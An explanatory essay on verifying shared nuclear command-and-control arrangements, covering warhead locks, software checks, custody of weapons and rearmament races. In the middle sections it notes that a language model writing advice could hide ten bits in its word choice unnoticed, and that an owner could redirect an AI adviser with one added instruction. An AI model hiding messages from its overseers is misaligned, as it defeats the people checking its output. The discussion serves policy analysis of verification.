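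Inspectors can more easily show that a particular building is empty. A radiation detector should register nothing unusual there, so the reading reveals no secrets. For this reason, Acton and his colleagues suggest starting with visits to empty storage sites. But inspectors first need to know which building to visit. The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification lists proving the absence of weapons among the subjects that need more work.

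### Equipment that neither side trusts

The question of who builds and guards the inspection equipment arose during the Cold War, when Simmons and his colleagues designed sensors to detect banned nuclear tests. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes the plan to put seismometers on each country's test sites, inside steel tubes in boreholes filled with concrete. Anyone who tried to dig one out would shake it, and it would record the disturbance.

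The readings also needed digital signatures to show that nobody had altered them on the way. If a government official had created the signing key, that government could have disowned an embarrassing reading by claiming the official had defected and forged it. The designers therefore had both sides seal the device before it created its own key, so that no person ever held a copy.

One country still had to build the device, and the other would suspect that the device had hidden functions. The proposed remedy was to make several devices and let the other side choose some at random to take apart. If the builder made ten and rigged one, and the other side dismantled nine, the rigged device would have only a one in ten chance of escaping inspection. Partners could check the vote counter in a shared lock in the same way. This would catch a device that differed from the agreed design, but not an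 unrecognised flaw in the design itself.

#### Ten bits and a thousand silos

A sensor can also leak secrets through messages that look harmless. Under President Carter, the United States considered moving 100 Minuteman missiles at random among 1,000 silos, so that a Soviet first strike would have to destroy all 1,000. To prove that there were only 100 missiles, a Soviet sensor in each silo would report whether the silo was full. The signed reports would go to Moscow through an American monitoring station, and were meant to show how many silos were full but not which ones.

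The signature could secretly reveal which silo a report came from. Some signature methods use a fresh random number each time, so the same message can have many valid signatures. A rigged sensor could keep trying random numbers until ten agreed bits of the signature matched its silo's number. Ten bits have 1,024 possible values, enough to identify one silo among 1,000. Finding a match would take about a thousand attempts on average, which is little work for a computer. Moscow could then read the silo's number from the signature and know where to aim, while the Americans would see only a valid signature on a report that the silo was full.

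The United States never built the system, but the discovery started the study of subliminal channels, a new branch of cryptography. One remedy is a signature method that allows only one valid signature per message. According to Anderson, a later missile treaty avoided the problem through sampling, in which the Russians named 20 silos for the Americans to uncover in view of satellites.

Any device that foreign partners helped build and that sent messages from a nuclear base or submarine would raise the same fear. A vote counter could send messages of fixed length and wording at fixed times, with only one valid signature for each, which would leave almost no room for a hidden message. A language model writing advice in ordinary sentences, however, could hide ten bits in its choice of words without anyone noticing.

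### Checking the software

To check that a device is running the approved vote-counting program, the partners' engineers could start by agreeing on the source code, the version that people write and read. Each country would translate it into machine instructions on its own computers, using the same tools and settings. If the engineers had set up this process carefully, every country would get an identical file. They could confirm this by comparing hashes, short codes computed from the file that change if even one bit of it changes.

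Each country would then sign the file, and the device would accept only a program that carried all the signatures. The owner could not install its own version without forging the others' signatures. A corrupted translation tool could still add a function that is not in the source code. Engineers could look for this by using tools from different suppliers and by reading the machine instructions, though reading them is practical only for a short program.

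Inspectors should not rely on the device to report its own fingerprint, because an altered program could store the approved fingerprint and display that instead. They would have to read the memory with their own equipment or install a fresh copy of the approved program that they had brought. The owner would worry about what else this equipment might do, so both sides would probably want to take samples of it apart too.

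Software updates could undo all this work. The specialists at Pugwash's Rome workshop listed restrictions on silent software updates among their examples of ways to reduce nuclear risk. In a shared system, members could require notice of every change, new tests and a signature from each government. This would slow repairs, because a serious flaw would remain in every lock until the last government signed.

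#### Identical code can behave differently

A program's behaviour also depends on its settings, data and hardware. Suppose a vote counter holds five keys for checking signatures, one for each government. If the government that owns the counter replaced the other four keys with keys of its own, it could cast all five votes. The program's fingerprint would still match the approved version, because the code would not have changed. Inspectors would have to check the keys, the clock and the chips as well as the code.

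An AI model is much harder to check. A fingerprint can show that two copies of the model are identical, but their answers also depend on the instructions and documents they receive. The owner could change its copy's advice without altering the model by adding one sentence to the instructions that tells it to treat reports from a certain radar as reliable. The partners could fingerprint the instructions too and keep records of everything the model read, but some of that material would be secret intelligence.

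Inspectors would also lack an agreed test of what the model will do. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that independent experts can repeat, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. AI has no equivalent measurement that would reveal harmful behaviour before it happens. Methods for working out what goes on inside neural networks are not yet mature enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

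Even a simple limit, such as a ban on AI in launch decisions, would be hard to verify. The owner could delete a model before a visit and copy it back afterwards, and a computer running a forbidden model may look the same as one running an ordinary program. Inspectors could more easily check where an AI system could send its output. They could confirm that no cable or radio link connected it to the lock, and seal the lock's connections so that nobody could add a link without leaving a trace. These checks would not stop the AI from influencing the people who vote.

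### Looking for a second launch channel

The Soviet Union kept its backup launch-command system, Perimetr, secret, so partners would have good reason to suspect that a state might have another way to send a launch order to its weapons. They could hardly search all of a network as large as the American one, and a new channel might need only a radio and a few trusted officers.

Partners could refuse consent during an exercise and check that the order went no further. That would test the official channel but would not reveal a secret one, because the weapons' owner would not use it while partners were watching.

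A lock inside the warhead, which the partners would want anyway, offers better protection than a search. A secret order might launch the missile, but the warhead would not detonate without the partners' consent. The partners could then concentrate on inspecting the warheads and would not need to inspect most of the owner's cables. They would still have to guard against unlocked weapons, wiring that bypasses the lock, and copies of their codes that the owner had recorded during a test. Changing the codes after each test would make those copies useless.

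### When inspections expose weaknesses

Mayhew and colleagues note that detailed, current information about nuclear weapons helps inspectors verify a treaty but also helps an enemy target the weapons. The problem is worse for NC3, which an enemy may be able to disable without destroying any weapons. A diagram of how a launch order travels would also show which links to cut, and engineers checking the software might find a flaw and tell only their own intelligence service. With five members, a spy in any one of the governments could be enough to leak this information.

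Pugwash's specialists had a related worry about AI-enabled surveillance. It might help verify agreements by giving states a detailed view of each other's forces, but it could also threaten the survival of those forces and encourage states to hide more. A state that believed inspections had left its missiles vulnerable might return to launch on warning, which would make a mistaken launch more likely.

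The partners could reduce this risk by inspecting as little of NC3 as possible. The lock and the vote counter should be safe to show, because a well-designed lock depends on secret codes rather than a secret design. Inspectors could test identical equipment in a laboratory instead of visiting a command centre. They could also check a submarine's weapons in port without learning where it patrols. Under Acton and his colleagues' plan, a country would announce a ten-day period in which a warhead convoy would leave, but not the exact day.

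Such limits on inspection weaken verification, because a party could hide a second channel or an unlocked weapon in any place closed to inspectors. Warning and communications systems would have to stay mostly closed, which is another reason to put the lock in the warhead.

### Whether to make promises that nobody can check

Pugwash's report argues that difficulties with verification should not prevent early agreement on basic rules, such as never letting AI make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. History offers some support for starting with what is possible. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections for a complete nuclear test ban, so in 1963 they banned only the tests they could detect from outside. Their 1972 agreement limiting missile launchers also relied on satellites and other intelligence. Treaty inspections of their missile bases began only after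 1987.

Each side could see for itself whether the other was keeping these early agreements, but satellites cannot show whether a general is following a computer's advice. Su and colleagues warn that a commitment to human control may provide no meaningful protection without working definitions, ways to hold people accountable and technical benchmarks. They quote other experts who say such commitments offer "little more than an illusion of safety". A government that believed a false promise might neglect its own precautions.

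Pugwash has the better argument about AI promises, provided that no state disarms or becomes less vigilant in return. If a rival breaks its promise to keep humans in control, the others are hardly worse off than if it had never promised. The promise also gives officials in a state that means to keep it a reason to object when somebody proposes automating a launch.

A promise to seek foreign consent is different, because the other members would lock their own weapons in exchange. Members should therefore not give up sole control until they can check each other's locks, which they cannot do today. They could start developing the methods before then. Acton and his colleagues recommend joint research on information barriers and practice inspections. A United Nations expert group on verifying nuclear disarmament is expected to begin work in 2027.

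## Limiting how fast a state can take back sole control

A state that keeps its weapons, designers and factories can leave a shared system, however good the lock and the inspections are. Its partners could then delay a launch but not prevent it. A practical measure of any design is therefore the time between a government's decision to leave and its first usable weapon.

### What sets the delay

How long a state would need to take back sole control depends on who guards the weapons, whether the warheads are mounted on missiles, and how quickly the state could replace the shared lock. Most published estimates are about the missiles, and Blair's *De-alerting Strategic Forces* gives the fullest set.

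The mildest of his physical measures uses a safety switch that every American Minuteman silo already has. Maintenance crews turn it to cut the missile off from launch signals while they work underground. If the crews left the switches in that position, and submarines went on patrol without certain electronic devices on their missile tubes, it would take about 24 hours to make most of the force ready again. Storing the warheads near the missiles, in neighboring empty silos or spare tubes on the same submarine, would increase this to days or weeks, and moving them to central depots would increase it to weeks or months.

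Estimates of how long it takes to operate the safety switches vary. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Simple Method for Taking U.S. Land-Based Nuclear Missiles Off High Alert* (2015) quotes Strategic Command's figure of four days for 580 missiles, but notes that crews needed no more than two days to switch off 450 missiles in 1991. Blair thought crews could switch 450 back on in about half a day. He assumed two teams for every ten missiles, an hour to prepare, an hour and a half at each silo and nine minutes' travel between silos. Each team would visit five silos, which takes 1 + (5 × 1.5) + (4 × 0.15), or about nine hours.

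These figures are for the whole force or most of it, but a unilateral launch needs only one weapon. Under Blair's assumptions, each of the 90 teams would finish its first silo after two and a half hours, so the president would have 90 missiles ready long before the half-day was over. The other options could also allow a first launch much sooner than their published estimates.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how long a nuclear state would need to replace a foreign-controlled lock in its warheads. The nearest figure is the six to eighteen months that analysts estimated Ukraine would need to gain control of Soviet missiles, and a state that had designed the warheads would presumably be faster. It would need no time if it had spare warheads without the lock. *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (Knox, 2026) estimated that the United States and Russia could each field hundreds more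 weapons within weeks of New START's expiry, so the partners would have to lock the reserves as well as the weapons in service.

The partners can use only the delay that remains after they detect the owner's attempt to take back control. Suppose an owner needs 60 days to replace its locks and 14 more to put the warheads back on missiles. If inspectors discover the lock work after a week, the partners have 67 days to respond. If they notice nothing until convoys leave the depot, they have 14 days.

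### Four kinds of custody

The table compares places to keep the weapons. Only the first row has published estimates for existing warheads.

| Who holds the weapons | Delay it might create | New danger |
|---|---|---|
| The owner | Hours to months, depending on where the warheads are; unknown for replacing the lock | Secret preparations; attacks on crowded depots |
| The owner and foreign guards, on the owner's soil | Little beyond the above, but an early alarm | The guards become hostages |
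| A third country | Unknown; depends on whether the host agrees to return them | The host seizes them, or an enemy attacks the host |
| An international body | Weeks to years if it owns only materials and plants; unknown if it owns finished weapons | Several countries seize what is on their soil |

#### The owner's own depots

Some states already keep part of their arsenal in central storage. A working group of the Euro-Atlantic Security Initiative reported that all of Russia's non-strategic warheads (those for shorter-range weapons) were said to be stored this way. *Lock Them Up* (Podvig and Serrat, 2017) proposed making this a binding and verifiable rule in Europe.

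In *A world without nuclear weapons* (2009), the economist Thomas Schelling thought that storing warheads separately from their missiles could make an arsenal easier to destroy. An enemy could disable a weapon by hitting the missile, the warhead or the road between them, and inspections would make it impossible to hide the depots. Blair, who favours separation, accepts that a few hidden weapons could threaten a whole stockpile if it were kept in a few depots. He would move to central storage only after inspectors could account for every warhead and all the major nuclear states had joined. He also suggests using about a hundred disused missile silos as hardened stores.

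#### Foreign guards

In *The Dilemma of Nuclear Weapons in the 21st Century*, former CIA director Turner (2001) proposed a version of this called strategic escrow. The United States would take 1,000 warheads off their missiles, move them at least 300 miles away and invite Russian observers to count them. The observers would have no control, and the United States could take the warheads back whenever it liked. Turner said the distance would create a real delay but didn't say how long it would be. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *A US Initiative to Cage the Nuclear Genie*, the eventual aim was to put every warhead in the world into internationally supervised storage.

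Arming the observers would probably delay a takeover by hours at most. The Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946 admitted that an international guard could be "little more than a token" against the host country's army. The main benefit is that the owner could no longer leave the arrangement quietly, because it would have to expel, detain or kill foreign soldiers, and their governments would know within minutes. But the owner could also hold those soldiers hostage to discourage a response.

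#### A third country

Storing the warheads abroad would do the most to stop a sudden launch, because if the host refused to return them, the owner might have to invade. But if an enemy attacked, the owner might get its weapons back too late or not at all, since the enemy could threaten the host's government or bomb its runways. If the host took the weapons for itself, it might eventually get past the lock, as the estimates for Ukraine suggest. A non-nuclear host would probably also break the Non-Proliferation Treaty by taking custody, while a nuclear-armed host would already have the skills to study the warheads.

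#### International ownership

Under the Baruch Plan, no country would have had finished weapons, but countries would have had an international authority's plants on their soil. Ford (2010) points out in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* that the planners hoped to deter countries from seizing these plants rather than prevent them from doing so, since rivals could respond by seizing the plants on their own soil.

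The delay would then be the time needed to build a weapon. Schelling noted that the United States took about five years to build its first two, but thought that a country like India, which already had the expertise, might need a few weeks or less. Ford also quoted proposals for states to keep the ability to rebuild a few dozen weapons within days or weeks, or hundreds within months, but these are policy targets and don't measure what any state can do. If the authority owned finished weapons instead, a country that seized them would only have to get past the lock.

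### Schelling's argument about rearmament

Schelling argued that in a world that had abolished nuclear weapons, "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis." His argument applies to any arrangement that states can reverse. Governments would still know how to build a bomb. If a major war seemed likely, every responsible government would have to assume that its rivals were about to rearm, and would start rearming itself. The first to finish could attack its rivals' laboratories and factories, or demand their surrender while it was the only one with weapons. So each would prepare in peacetime to win the race, with practised plans for rebuilding its weapons and a list of foreign sites to destroy.

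In *Freezer Burn, Part II*, Bollfrass (2009) replies that Schelling overrates what a few bombs can do. Bollfrass argues that destroying cities has not won wars and that a small arsenal is poorly suited to defeating armies. A government would weigh the costs of rearming, including a conventional attack by the other powers, and might well decide against it. This is a fair objection to the idea that rearmament would be irresistible. But Bollfrass assumes that the major powers would have settled their worst disputes and built a strong system of enforcement before disarming, and members of a shared system might have done neither.

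In *Shared responsibilities for nuclear disarmament*, Sagan (2009) argues that the ability to rearm could also keep the peace, because each state would know that its rivals could rearm too. He quotes the British official Michael Quinlan, who thought this relied on worldwide wisdom that nobody should count on. Sagan answers that a world with nuclear arsenals relies on wisdom even more, and that mistakes in such a world have worse consequences.

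Michael Mazarr, whom Ford quotes, thought it highly unlikely that states would plan to fire weapons as soon as they had reassembled them. Ford is unconvinced, because the first state to rearm would have a strong reason to strike unless its rival's means of rebuilding could survive an attack. Some physicists have proposed putting those means in deep tunnels. But factories, stored materials, missiles and the links between them would all have to survive, and Ford thinks protecting them all would be harder than protecting a submarine that already carries its weapons.

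Schelling's fear is most convincing when one side could get far ahead before the other noticed. Suppose two states each need 30 days to regain usable weapons. If one starts in secret and the other starts as soon as it finds out, ten days later, the first will have a monopoly for ten days. The monopoly would last just as long if both needed 90 days. A longer delay gives diplomats more time, but only faster detection shortens the monopoly.

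A shared lock has an advantage here over separation or abolition, because a state that broke the agreement would have to replace its locks, while the others could vote to open theirs. Under the rule that requires the owner and two of the four other members, a threatened owner would need agreement from two of the three members left after the group excluded the violator. It could be ready within hours of the vote if its warheads were already on missiles, but if it had to collect them from a distant depot, the violator might be ready first. Members who trusted the lock might therefore prefer to leave locked warheads on their missiles. They would also need firm evidence of a breach, or an owner could falsely accuse a rival to get its own weapons released.

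### Leaving lawfully and breaking the rules

Arms treaties usually allow a member to leave. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice and a statement that extraordinary events have endangered the country's supreme interests. The treaty banning nuclear tests has a similar clause requiring six months' notice. The US National Academies' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) observes that the United States would need more than six months to prepare a test, so the notice period would not delay it.

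In a shared system, the notice period could easily be longer than the time a government would physically need to regain sole control of its weapons. A government that had promised six months' notice but could regain control in two months could ignore the last four months. The notice period would still help a government that meant to leave lawfully and wanted to avoid alarming its neighbours.

The treaty would also have to specify what the partners do with their shares of the code when the notice period ends. Hardly any state would sign if the partners could keep their shares, because foreign governments could then block it from using its own arsenal indefinitely. Requiring the partners to hand over their shares therefore seems the only realistic arrangement. A leader willing to wait could then regain sole control without violating the treaty, but the arrangement would still prevent a unilateral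 launch during the notice period, which would outlast most crises.

Sagan suggests ways to make leaving less attractive. The Security Council could declare in advance that it would treat withdrawal by a state caught breaking its safeguards as a threat to international peace. Suppliers could require a state that withdrew to shut down and return sensitive nuclear equipment. These measures might work on a state that depends on foreign equipment, but they would have little effect on the United States or Russia, which can veto Council resolutions and make their own weapons.

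In the Carnegie Endowment's *Enforcement and the Relative Silence on Verification* (2010), George Perkovich and James Acton consider enforcement harder and more important than verification. They think someone would inevitably need the authority and means to use force. The dispute over Baruch's sanctions shows how hard it is to agree on that authority. Sagan is more hopeful. He thinks major powers that could no longer rely on their own arsenals would be more afraid of a state that cheated, and so would act sooner.

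The partners might also prefer not to look for violations. Ford cites David Kay, an experienced weapons inspector, who warned that governments tend to overlook violations when admitting them would force painful choices. Allied inspectors, for example, ignored evidence that Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles between the world wars. Bombing a nuclear power's depots would be an extremely painful choice because it might start the war the partners wanted to prevent.

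The partners could more credibly promise responses that would serve their interests after a breach anyway, such as unlocking their own weapons, ending military cooperation and imposing sanctions. In a 2012 Brookings paper, Michael O'Hanlon similarly wanted any treaty abolishing nuclear weapons to include clear rules for how major powers might rearm after a violation. Such rules would give a cheat less to gain, but following them would end the shared system.

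### Simpler measures

Governments could reduce some of the same dangers without AI, a shared lock or anyone else's consent. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) distinguishes between accidental launches, caused by something like a computer fault, unauthorised launches, and launches a president orders because of a false warning. Most of the measures below work better against these three kinds of launch than against a leader determined to strike.

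| Measure | Launches it addresses | How others could check | Main reason for resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating warheads from missiles | Accidental, unauthorised and false-warning launches; slows a deliberate one | Inspecting missiles, silos and depots | Warheads in depots are easier to destroy |
| Lowering alert levels | The same, with a shorter delay | Visiting a sample of silos | An enemy might attack before the forces were ready again |
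| Ending launch on warning | False-warning launches | Very hard if only the plans change | A first strike might destroy land-based missiles |
| No first use | Deliberate first strikes, if the leader keeps the promise | No direct way | Allies want protection against other attacks |
| Crisis hotlines | False-warning launches and those that follow a misunderstanding | Regular test calls | Little open opposition, but some reluctance to share information |

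#### Separation and lower alert

Turning off the silo switches is cheap and would also hinder a deliberate launch of land-based missiles. A president who wanted to fire the missiles would first have to send out dozens of crews to turn the switches back on. The crews might ask why, and a rival might see them moving. The president could still use submarines that were ready to fire.

The Obama administration considered lower alert rates and rejected them. NTI's *Reframing the Nuclear De-Alerting Debate* quotes the administration's conclusion that lower rates could give an enemy "the incentive to attack before 're-alerting' was complete". This is the race Schelling described, but over a shorter period. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Report* responds that states already plan to raise their readiness in a crisis, and that a race lasting three months is much better than one lasting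 three hours. That argument is persuasive if enough weapons can survive an attack in the meantime, but otherwise the longer race also leaves states vulnerable for longer.

Congress has sided with the sceptics. The House Armed Services Committee's *Strategic Deterrence Legislative Summary* lists a ban on reducing the alert status of land-based missiles or cutting their number below 400. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight*, Congress has also turned the 400-missile minimum from a yearly spending restriction into a lasting requirement.

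Separation is easier to verify than a lower alert level, but Acton and colleagues worry that it could prompt attacks in a war, because a country unsure whether a depot held warheads might strike it to prevent their use. They cite the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, where the possible presence of warheads raises tension even if there are none. Inspections could settle the question for a while in peacetime, but not after fighting had started.

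#### Ending launch on warning

The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly called in July 2026 for states to move away from launch on warning and extend the time for decisions. A government could do this by removing the prompt options from its war plans. Blair estimated that restoring the old procedures would take many days, but he rated the change poorly for transparency because foreigners can't see a war plan's contents. Combining the change with the silo switches would give them something to inspect.

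#### No first use

A promise never to use nuclear weapons first and a shared lock are both meant to prevent an unprovoked strike on one leader's order. But the promise leaves that leader able to break it. Partners would have to judge its credibility from indirect signs, such as whether the state kept its warheads in storage.

The United States has refused to make the promise largely because of its allies. Turner traces the policy to an American assurance that it would use nuclear weapons if the Warsaw Pact was overwhelming Western Europe in a conventional war. Sagan describes a more recent case in which Japanese ambassador Yukio Satoh wanted the United States to threaten nuclear retaliation if North Korea used chemical or biological weapons. Sagan would have the United States promise its allies nuclear retaliation only for nuclear attacks, and have the allies build up their conventional forces.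 He admits that some allies would not accept this easily.

#### Hotlines

A hotline lets one government ask another to explain something alarming quickly, but it helps only if the other government answers and is believed. The European Leadership Network wants governments to test existing lines regularly, open new ones where none exist, and agree on how to use them when AI fails or a cyberattack disrupts communications. Advance notice of missile launches and large exercises would prevent some alarms. Acton and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that China and the United States had no dedicated channel for arms control notices like the one between Washington and Moscow. By creating one, China would have tacitly accepted that openness can be useful, which it had not yet done.
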